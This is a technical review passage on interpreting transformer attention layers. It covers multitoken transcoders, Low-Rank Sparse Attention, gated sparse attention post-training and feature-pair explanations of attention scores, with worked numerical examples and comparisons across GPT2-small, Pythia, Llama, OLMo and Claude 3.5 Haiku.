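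Two cases set the limits on $\beta$. In the first, two independent skip-trigrams each need one direction of size 1 in the QK part and one in the OV part. Two separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 2 in total. A single head for both has nuclear norms of 2 and 2, so its penalty is $4^\beta$, which is more than 2 when $\beta$ is above one half. In the second case, an induction head can match three kinds of token and copy three kinds of information. Keeping this behaviour in one head gives a penalty of $9^\beta$, while splitting it into a head for every combination gives a total of 9, which is larger when $\beta$ is below 1. A $\beta$ between one half and 1 therefore favours separating unrelated rules but keeping a broad behaviour together.

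Some heads of the new layer implemented specific skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mainly suspect that the training was poorly tuned. The layer was hard to scale to large numbers of heads, it had many settings to choose, and they had no clear metric for comparing results. They think the approach could probably work, but not easily.

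They then turned to a simpler layer, the multitoken transcoder, which they also used as evidence for attention head superposition. It borrows the original layer's attention patterns instead of learning its own. Unit $i$ has an encoder that gives it an activation $z_i$ at each source position, a set of weights $m_{ik}$ that mixes the patterns of the original heads, and a fixed decoder vector $d_i$:

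$$\hat y_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{t'} \Big(\sum_k m_{ik}\,A^k_{t,t'}\Big)\, z_i(h_{t'}) .$$

In versions with 100,000 units, trained on an 18-layer model, many units had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The mixing weights can be negative, so some units attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If those weights are 1 and −1, such a unit outputs 0 when its feature has a strength of 3 on both tokens, and 3 when the feature has that strength on the current token but is absent from the previous one. The patterns come from the original heads, so this layer can show what moved and between which positions, but not why the model attended there.

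### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues went back to learning the attention patterns, but fixed the size of every head's OV part in advance. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, dates from April 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each Lorsa head has the usual query and key matrices, a value vector $w_v$ in place of the value matrix, and an output vector $w_o$ in place of the output matrix. Its activation at position $t$ is a single number:

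$$z_t = \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\,(w_v \cdot x_{t'}) .$$

At each position, the layer keeps the $K$ heads with the largest activations and adds up their outputs:

$$\hat y_t = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z^h_t\,w^h_o .$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y_t$ and the original layer's output, with no other penalty.

For example, suppose a head responds to names of weekdays, and a three-token text begins with "Monday". The value vector gives readings of 4, 0 and −1 on the three tokens, and the output vector is (0.6, 0.8).

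| Position | Attention to tokens 1, 2, 3 | Activation $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | (2.4, 3.2) |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.6 + 0 − 0.05 = 3.55 | (2.13, 2.84) |

The head's outputs always lie along the same direction. If $K$ is 64 and 64 other heads have activations above 2 at the second position, this head adds nothing there, although it may still be active at the other two positions. The terms in each sum show where the activation came from. At the third position, nearly all of it came from "Monday". He et al. call this breakdown the *z pattern*.

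Separate query and key matrices for thousands of heads would need too many parameters, so groups of heads share them. For Pythia-160M, each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares one pair of query and key matrices, which project to 64 dimensions, as in the original heads. For a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, each pair has $128d$ weights, or $2d$ per head. The value and output vectors bring the total to $4d$ weights per head.

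| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK parts per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |

He and colleagues trained such layers for every attention layer of both models, using 800 million tokens of text for each model.

### Accuracy and scores

In one test, standard Lorsa layers, with randomly initialised QK parts, left 11.3 per cent of the variance unexplained. Lorsa generally had a higher reconstruction error than an SAE on the same attention output, as expected, because it has the harder task, like a transcoder. The two methods' errors also tended to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions. Part of the attention output is therefore hard for both to reconstruct, perhaps because it consists of very rare features or is not sparse.

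Most of the heads are never active, even after a search for better training settings, so a layer with 6,000 heads has fewer than 3,000 working ones. SAEs on attention outputs have the same problem. Wang and colleagues address it with projected starting directions, which they report also reduce the number of dead units in replacement layers such as Lorsa.

To compare interpretability, He and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on Pythia-160M, sampled 100 units from each network and computed AutoInterp scores with GPT-4o. The descriptions came from eight passages that strongly activated the unit. The test used four more such passages and four random ones, so it hardly covered weak activations. Testing both the activations and their breakdown by source token in each of the model's 12 layers gave 24 comparisons. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and the SAEs in three, while the other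 15 showed no significant difference. With a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference among the 24, so some of the nine are probably real, but they do not clearly favour either method.

### Finer versions of known heads

He et al. looked for Lorsa heads that resemble heads known from earlier work. To test whether a head's output matters for a task, they used path patching. They removed one head's output at a time, let the effect reach the prediction only through MLP layers and the residual stream, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. To interpret a head, they relied on the passages that activated it most strongly and on the z patterns.

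They found these kinds of head in Pythia-160M:

- Induction heads for particular content. One copies only the word "you", for example when "thank" occurs again after an earlier "thank you". Others handle surnames, abbreviations or Italian text.
- A successor head, which attends to the previous number and predicts the next one. Earlier work had found that ordinary successor heads also complete acronyms and copy tokens.
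- Attention-sink heads, which attend to the marker at the beginning of the text. The marker is the same in every text, so such a head's activation can only reflect how much attention is left over from other tokens.

The "you" head draws almost equally on two original heads in layer 5. Path patching on the original model confirmed that both perform induction, although one has a much larger effect than the other. Lorsa represents this behaviour with one activation and one attention pattern, whereas a study of single heads would split it in two.

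It is less clear how often this happens. For each Lorsa head, He and colleagues counted the original heads needed to account for 90 per cent of its output. They report in the main text that about a quarter of Lorsa heads come from several original heads, but their appendix puts the share at about half: a quarter come from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more. Either share supports the idea that original heads divide some of their work. But the count compares only outputs, so it does not show that the original heads' attention has the same causes as the Lorsa head's.

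In Llama-3.1-8B, six Lorsa heads move the two numbers in the prompt "36+62=" to the final position. For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. For the second number, the other three heads respond to numbers ending in 2, numbers from 55 to 99, and numbers from 38 to 63, which leaves only 62. The researchers derived these conditions by recording each head's activity on a 100-by-100 grid of sums, so the conditions cover the heads' behaviour on this template much better than a few examples that activate them strongly would.

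Other heads in this model attend from every later token in a passage to words about the passage's topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. After inspecting where these heads attend, He et al. hypothesize that they keep the topic available for later predictions.

### One output direction and several meanings

A head limited to writing in a single output direction can still do so under varied conditions, as the arithmetic heads show. In additions, one head in layer 15 responds when the second number ends in 4. In subtractions it responds when the smaller number ends in 4, and in multiplications when the second number is 4, 24 or 40. In ordinary text, its strongest activations include a football team's 4-4-2 formation. A description such as "something to do with four" would not predict these individual cases. Another head responds to numbers around 62 and its multiples in multiplication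 and division, but shows no such pattern in addition or subtraction. He and colleagues describe such heads as selecting numbers by several unrelated rules of thumb.

The value vector can also mix meanings. It has a positive dot product with any feature whose direction partly aligns with it, and a residual stream with thousands of overlapping features contains many of these. The TopK rule removes small accidental dot products, but a large one can still activate the head.

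One-dimensional heads can also be too narrow. Induction may take many dimensions, and Lorsa has to split it into separate heads, such as one for "you" and another for surnames. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, three heads received the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses".

Jermyn and colleagues tested whether attention behaviours have a natural size. They grouped the units of their multitoken transcoder by the mixture of original patterns each one uses, since units with the same pattern differ only in what they move. The group sizes followed a smooth distribution, whereas one would expect many small groups and a few large ones if most behaviours were either simple skip-trigrams or broad copying. Group sizes from an SAE trained on two layers together were also smoothly distributed. This suggests that fixing the size at one is a convenient choice for the replacement layer and does not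 reflect how behaviours are divided in the original layer.

### Shared attention patterns

All 64 Lorsa heads that share a QK part have the same attention pattern, so the Pythia layer has about 500 times as many heads as the original but only eight times as many patterns. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head, apart from the sparsity rule on its individual output dimensions. The heads in some groups have related functions, while those in others have no clear connection.

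In a mixed group, a head's z pattern can be clearer than the shared attention pattern, because it combines the attention weights with that head's value readings. Suppose the shared pattern gives half its weight to an earlier digit and half to part of a web address. One head's value vector has readings of 4 on the digit and 0 on the address, and another's has 0 and 4, so both heads have an activation of 2. The first head's z pattern shows only the digit and the second's shows only the address. Each head therefore seems to have one simple job, but neither z pattern explains why the model attended to both tokens.

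He and colleagues would have preferred an independent, one-dimensional QK part for every head, but accuracy fell too much when the QK parts were smaller than the original's. It also fell sharply when a layer had fewer separate QK parts than the original had heads. They suggest that some patterns may need many dimensions. For example, an induction head has to match the current token against whatever token came before each earlier position, and every possible token adds a feature to compare. Jermyn and colleagues likewise struggled to reproduce attention patterns from one-dimensional query and key features.

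Researchers can still test which features influence a shared pattern. For each Lorsa head, He and colleagues removed one SAE feature at a time from the queries or the keys and measured how much the pattern changed. For the "you" head, the important features on the query side were for tokens such as "with", "thank" and "do". On the key side, they were for "you" itself and for directly following one of those tokens. These features fit induction well. But He and colleagues scored each feature by its largest effect across a million tokens, so a feature could rank highly because of a single large effect.

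### Whether the copies attend like the original

A Lorsa layer can match the original attention layer's output while attending to different tokens. He et al. compared three ways of setting its QK weights. The unexplained variance was 11.3 per cent when the weights started from random values and 11.2 per cent when they started from the original heads' weights and were trained further. It was 12.4 per cent when the original weights were kept fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns QK weights that capture something absent from the original ones.

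That is a problem for explaining the original layer, which produces its output with exactly those weights. If the best copy needs different attention patterns, an explanation of why a Lorsa head attended to a token may not hold for the model itself. However, keeping the original weights reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, and a copy restricted in this way would take its attention patterns from the model.

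The same question applies even more to gated attention blocks. In the toy models, the original layer spread a rule over several heads, and the copy put it in one. The copy therefore shows what the layer does but not how its heads do it. If the original relies on one head cancelling another, it will make mistakes wherever the cancellation is imperfect, and a copy without cancellation cannot be used to predict them. Mathwin and colleagues did not extensively compare the internal behaviour of the original and the copy. To keep the copy closer to the original, they tried initialising it with noisy duplicates of the original weights, but random initialisation separated the rules more reliably.

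### Replacing attention and MLP layers together

Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs using cross-layer transcoders to replace the MLP layers, but took the attention patterns as given. With Lorsa, the attention steps can also become units in the graph. In a first test on a two-layer transformer, He and colleagues replaced the attention layers with Lorsa and the MLP layers with transcoders. They could trace an induction circuit from start to finish, including the features that determined where the second layer attended. The model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. In their larger models, early attempts to find Lorsa heads that supply the queries or keys of heads in later layers failed.

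Their group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since extended the combination to language models of a more useful size under the name *complete replacement models*. The first ones date from 12 February 2026, according to the release notes for *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software package for training sparse networks of this kind. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the interpretability website Neuronpedia could generate the corresponding graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia lists its copy of these layers as having about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active per token.

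For each Lorsa head in a graph, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the features that contributed most to the head's attention, individually and in query-key feature pairs. This addresses the main gap in earlier circuits. However, if heads share QK parts, as in the 2025 design, heads with different functions will have the same explanation for attending to a given token. This kind of explanation also does not require a replacement layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs.

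A complete replacement model replaces both the MLP and attention layers, so it accumulates the reconstruction errors of both. Replacing only the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders had already changed many of a model's predictions.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the same combination to BT4, a transformer from the chess program LC0. BT4 represents a board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and the researchers trained the transcoders and Lorsa layers on 800 million tokens from games on the chess site Lichess. They believe this is the first sparse decomposition of a full transformer, although He and colleagues had already done the same for their two-layer model. Chess also allows a better test of what the units mean. For example, a program can use the rules to determine whether a piece is under attack, then compare the answer with a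 unit's activation on any number of boards, including those where the unit is only weakly active. The researchers report the first such rule-based validation for LC0, comparing the units with concepts from chess theory.

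## Making attention patterns sparse and explaining them

Lorsa and similar replacement layers limit how many heads write to a position. Also limiting how many positions each head reads from makes it easier to see where information came from. The two kinds of sparsity are separate. If three heads write to a position but each averages over 50 earlier tokens, there are few heads to explain but 150 connections between tokens.

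Most methods called "sparse attention" limit each token's attention to certain positions, such as a window of nearby tokens, to save computation on long texts. Designers often choose the pattern in advance, so it reveals little about which tokens the model needs. For interpretability, the model itself should learn which connections it can drop.

### A gate on every connection

Because the softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add gates to a finished language model and train it further. (Their paper is a revised version of *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*.) Each head has a gate for every edge, which is a pair of a current position $t$ and a source position $t'$. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the head's own query and key determine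 the probability that it opens:

$$P(g_{t,t'} = 1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(q_t\cdot k_{t'}), \qquad q_t = W_Q h_t,\quad k_{t'} = W_K h_{t'} .$$

The head then adds $\sum_{t'} g_{t,t'}\,A_{t,t'}\,W_O W_V h_{t'}$ to the residual stream. The gates add no new weights, so the original model's weights can be used unchanged. As in gated attention blocks, a head with all its gates closed adds nothing.

For example, the softmax in a head of size 64 divides each dot product by 8. Suppose the current token has a dot product of 16 with one earlier token and −8 with three others. The softmax gives the first of these a weight of 0.87 and the others 0.04 each, so an ordinary head still takes some information from all four. The gates open with a probability of almost 1 for the first and 0.0003 for each of the others, so the gated head nearly always reads from the first alone.

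The sparsity cost is the expected number of open gates, $\sum_{t,t'} \mathrm{sigmoid}(q_t\cdot k_{t'})$, which is an L0 count of edges. Training uses a smooth approximation to the gates' random choice to obtain gradients. Instead of choosing a penalty strength, Draye and colleagues choose the highest cross-entropy $\tau$ that they will accept and minimise the number of edges under that limit. In practice, they solve

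$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_\theta\;\Big[\textstyle\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[\text{edges in layer } \ell] + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathrm{CE}$ for its cross-entropy. When the loss is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When it is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training removes more edges.

### The method's origin in models of moving objects

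The gate and the constraint come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move. It is meant to have an edge between two objects only when one is about to affect the other, so two billiard balls should have an edge just before they collide but not when they are far apart.

Ignoring all attention weights below a threshold does not reliably find such edges in an ordinary transformer. A model can predict perfectly from a token with a weight of 0.1 while making no use of what it reads from another with a weight of 0.6. A threshold of 0.2 would then keep the irrelevant edge and delete the necessary one.

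The true edges are known in simulated scenes, so Lei and colleagues could count the mistakes. In a version of the game Pong, SPARTAN's graphs differed from the true ones by 1.5 edges on average, compared with 6.4 for an ordinary transformer. In a simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the figures were 1.2 and 6.3. The two models predicted about equally well, and the ordinary transformer had the advantage of a threshold chosen using the true graphs. This is good evidence that the gates find the right connections in such scenes, but there is no list of true edges to check against for a language model.

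Information can also travel between tokens in several steps. SPARTAN therefore penalises the number of paths through all its layers, which it gets from the product

$$(A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I).$$

Here $A^\ell$ contains the open gates in layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries each token's information forward. If token 2 attends to token 1 in the first layer and token 3 attends to token 2 in the second, the product contains a path from token 1 to token 3, although neither layer has an edge between them. The language-model version only adds up the edges in each layer, so anyone reading its attention patterns still has to trace these indirect paths.

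### How much attention remains

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT2-small and the open model OLMo-7B. They trained all of GPT2-small's weights, but only low-rank corrections to OLMo-7B's.

| | GPT2-small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original cross-entropy | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Highest cross-entropy allowed | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |
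| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the limit, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. The rise in loss is small, but it is measured against the original models, which did not receive the same extra training. In a preliminary experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens. The two had comparable losses and found a fact in a long text almost equally well, with accuracies of 91.8 and 91.9 per cent on one test.

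The percentages are hard to compare because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the text's length. In a text of 64 tokens, each head has 2,080 possible edges, counting only those from each token to itself and earlier tokens. If the percentages refer to these, GPT2-small keeps about five edges per head, or one for every 14 positions, and OLMo keeps slightly more than one per position. The sparse Llama model keeps about 0.4 per cent, but with texts of 8,192 tokens this would be about 16 edges per position in every head.

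In GPT2-small, the gates also make attention sparse over heads. An average position has about ten open edges across all 144 heads, so most heads write nothing there. A TopK rule could not do this, because even with $K=1$ every head would keep one edge at every position, giving 144 edges per position, about 14 times as many.

The heads also have less need to put unused attention on the first token. In the original GPT2-small, attention to that token stays high through the later layers, but in the sparse version it falls to roughly zero from the sixth layer onwards.

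### Reading an algorithm from the pattern

The four-layer transformer for two-digit addition is the clearest illustration. The ordinary version spread information over all positions. Draye and colleagues trained a second version with gates and a fixed penalty on edges, and its attention followed the addition method children learn at school.

To add 47 and 38, for example, the first layer reads 7 and 8 for the units digit of the answer and 4 and 3 for the tens digit. The second layer passes on a carry only if there is one, so it would have an extra edge for 47 + 38, where the units add up to 15, but not for 42 + 35. A person can see from the pattern which digits the model combines and whether it carries.

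The attention pattern doesn't show how the model adds 4 and 3, or how it detects that 7 + 8 is more than 9. The model does the addition after the head has moved the digits, and it may detect the carry in an MLP layer or when it compares queries and keys. Addition also has a known algorithm in which each step uses few tokens, while a task that depends on a whole paragraph may have no equally sparse solution.

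### Circuits in the sparse models

To compare circuits in the language models, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and the same sentence with 1301 in place of 1363. They replaced one head's activation at a time with its activation on the second prompt and measured how much the model's preference for a right answer fell. They then ranked the heads by this effect and kept just enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for 90 per cent of the preference. They did the same for individual edges.

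To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT2-small needed nine heads, while the original needed 61. Across the classical circuit tasks on both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Training had already removed more than 99 per cent of all edges, so the reduction in edges is less impressive than it sounds. The reduction in heads is more informative because it means the remaining edges are concentrated in fewer places.

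Part of the difference may come from the ranking. If two heads in a dense model can each do the same job, replacing one changes little because the other can compensate. Both then rank low and are added to the list only after many other heads. The dense model might have a smaller circuit that this method cannot find.

The sparse model's circuits also differ from the original's in which heads and edges they use. About 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in both models. Single edges overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. But it means that a circuit found in the sparse model is weak evidence about how the original works.

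### Whether a head with few edges has one meaning

Fewer edges make a head's connections easier to follow, but the penalty does little to make each head monosemantic. As with gated attention blocks, the penalty is no higher for one head that applies unrelated rules at different positions than for several specialised heads.

The penalty can even favour heads that mix unrelated features, because it counts an edge once, however many features the edge carries. If a token holds two unrelated pieces of information that the model needs at the same later position, one head can carry both over a single edge, while two specialised heads would need two edges.

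The circuit results do not show whether the gated heads are more monosemantic, because they count how many heads a task needs rather than how many tasks each head serves. The nine heads that copy letters could all have other uses. Draye and colleagues claim only that sparsity makes circuits simpler, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Singh (2026) makes a more general point in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods: attention weights alone do not reliably reveal the algorithm a model uses. To test for monosemanticity, one could train SAEs on the gated heads' outputs and count each head's unrelated roles, as Kissane and colleagues did for the original GPT2-small.

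### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

It is also possible to leave the model unchanged and explain why its heads attend where they do. The score that a head gives to a pair of tokens, before the softmax, depends on one vector from each. If an SAE writes both vectors as sums of features, one can multiply out the score. Let $z_i(t)$ be the activation of feature $i$ at position $t$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector. Leaving out normalisation and the scaling by head size,

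$$q_t\cdot k_{t'} = \sum_{i,j} z_i(t)\,z_j(t')\;\big(d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with the bias and the SAE's error}.$$

Each term in the sum pairs a feature of the current token (the query side) with a feature of the earlier token (the key side). The bracketed expression is the pair's strength and is fixed after training.

Kamath and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair contributed independently to the attention on "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matched a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other.

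To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both pairs have a strength of 0.5 and both query features have an activation of 2. Suppose the text also mentions an Aunt Sally, and that the head can attend only to the three tokens in the table.

| Earlier token | "Mary" × "token after Mary" | "Aunt" × "aunt" | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 | 5 | 0.946 |
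| Sally | 0 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 | 0.047 |
| Whenever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

The aunt pair supplies 2 of the 5 points for "Sue", but also 2 points for "Sally". Without it, "Sue" still gets 20 times as much attention as "Sally". The aunt pair increases attention to names of aunts relative to other words, but only the "Mary" pair increases attention to "Sue" relative to "Sally". Explaining the score for one token is therefore not enough to explain the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and still have to look by hand for the pairs that reduce a head's attention to other tokens.

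In many current models the score also depends on the distance between the tokens, which the features do not fully capture.

They tested some of their explanations by changing features only where the heads compute their scores. After "Aunt Sally" and a second "Aunt", Haiku normally predicts "Sally". When they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. This is stronger evidence than the list of pairs alone because it shows the features affect both the attention and the answer.

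The method also helped explain how the model chooses an option in a multiple-choice question. Heads that attended to the right option responded to a "correct answer" feature there, more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. It remained unclear how the model computed that feature, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Reducing the number of pairs

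If each token has 50 active features, a single attention score involves 2,500 feature pairs. Franco and Crovella use singular vectors instead, and need at most 64 terms per score in GPT2-small. They can also trace where the signal came from in a single run of the model by measuring how much each earlier head wrote along the important directions. But someone still has to work out what the singular vectors represent. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses small subspaces that people can interpret, and a score is high when the features of both tokens align within one of them.

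Researchers have also trained dictionaries specifically for attention. In three layers of GPT2-small, they used two sparse networks, one for queries and one for keys. An ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce the query and key vectors in full, although much of their variation has no effect on the attention pattern. For example, if a token's score falls from −10 to −20 while another token's score is 5, the pattern hardly changes. The two networks were therefore trained to reproduce the original attention pattern, as measured by KL divergence.

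A second round of training multiplied the strength of every pair in every head by a trainable mask and penalised the mask's non-zero entries, so as to keep only the pairs that mattered. Each network had 2,400 units, so the 12 heads had about 69 million possible pairs, of which 25,000 to 51,000 remained. These counts exaggerate the sparsity, because 80 to 95 per cent of the units were dead. Among pairs of live units, the mask removed 80 to 90 per cent. The reconstructed patterns were accurate, but many units and pairs were still hard to interpret.

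One query-side unit was active on a large share of tokens and made no sense by itself. Its strongest key-side partner was active only on the marker at the beginning of the text. The unit apparently makes heads attend to that marker when they have no useful information to move. Neither the unit's activations nor the attention pattern alone would have made this clear.

### When many heads share a behaviour

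Explaining one head's scores is only part of the task if several heads produce the same behaviour. In the experiment with two dictionaries, the same pair of query and key units contributed most to the attention on names in two heads of layer 10. The query unit was active where a name was likely to come next, and the key unit was active on names. Earlier work had found that one of these heads copies names and the other suppresses them. The pair explains why both heads attend to names, but their opposite effects come from their OV circuits.

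Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection between two features. This is difficult when the features are many layers apart, because information can pass through any head in each layer or skip the layer. With 12 heads per layer, there are $13^3 = 2{,}197$ routes through three layers. They avoid this problem by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. However, connections through MLP layers then no longer have the fixed strengths that transcoders provide.

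To change the model's answer, they usually had to intervene on many heads, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the total in the "Aunt Sally" example. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed less than half as many heads for the same effect. A test that switches off one head at a time can therefore miss heads that matter.

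Feature pairs sometimes give a simple description of shared behaviour. When Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. The pairs suggest that these heads have a single role, checking whether two things fit together, whereas the tokens alone might suggest unrelated roles in fruit and arithmetic. However, Kamath and colleagues have tested few kinds of statement.

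Sparse attention can make this analysis easier. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT2-small and compared ten circuits. The sparse model needed, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 per cent of the influence between two features. Analysing one circuit took several minutes instead of several hours, because closed gates have no influence and need no calculation.

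For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence of the "large" features on the prediction "small". In the original model, it took more than 40 heads to carry the same share. Features for "opposite" and "large" determined the keys of the five heads, while features for text in quotation marks mainly determined their queries. This explains where the heads attend, but the behaviour is still spread across five heads, and the explanation applies to the retrained model, not necessarily the original.
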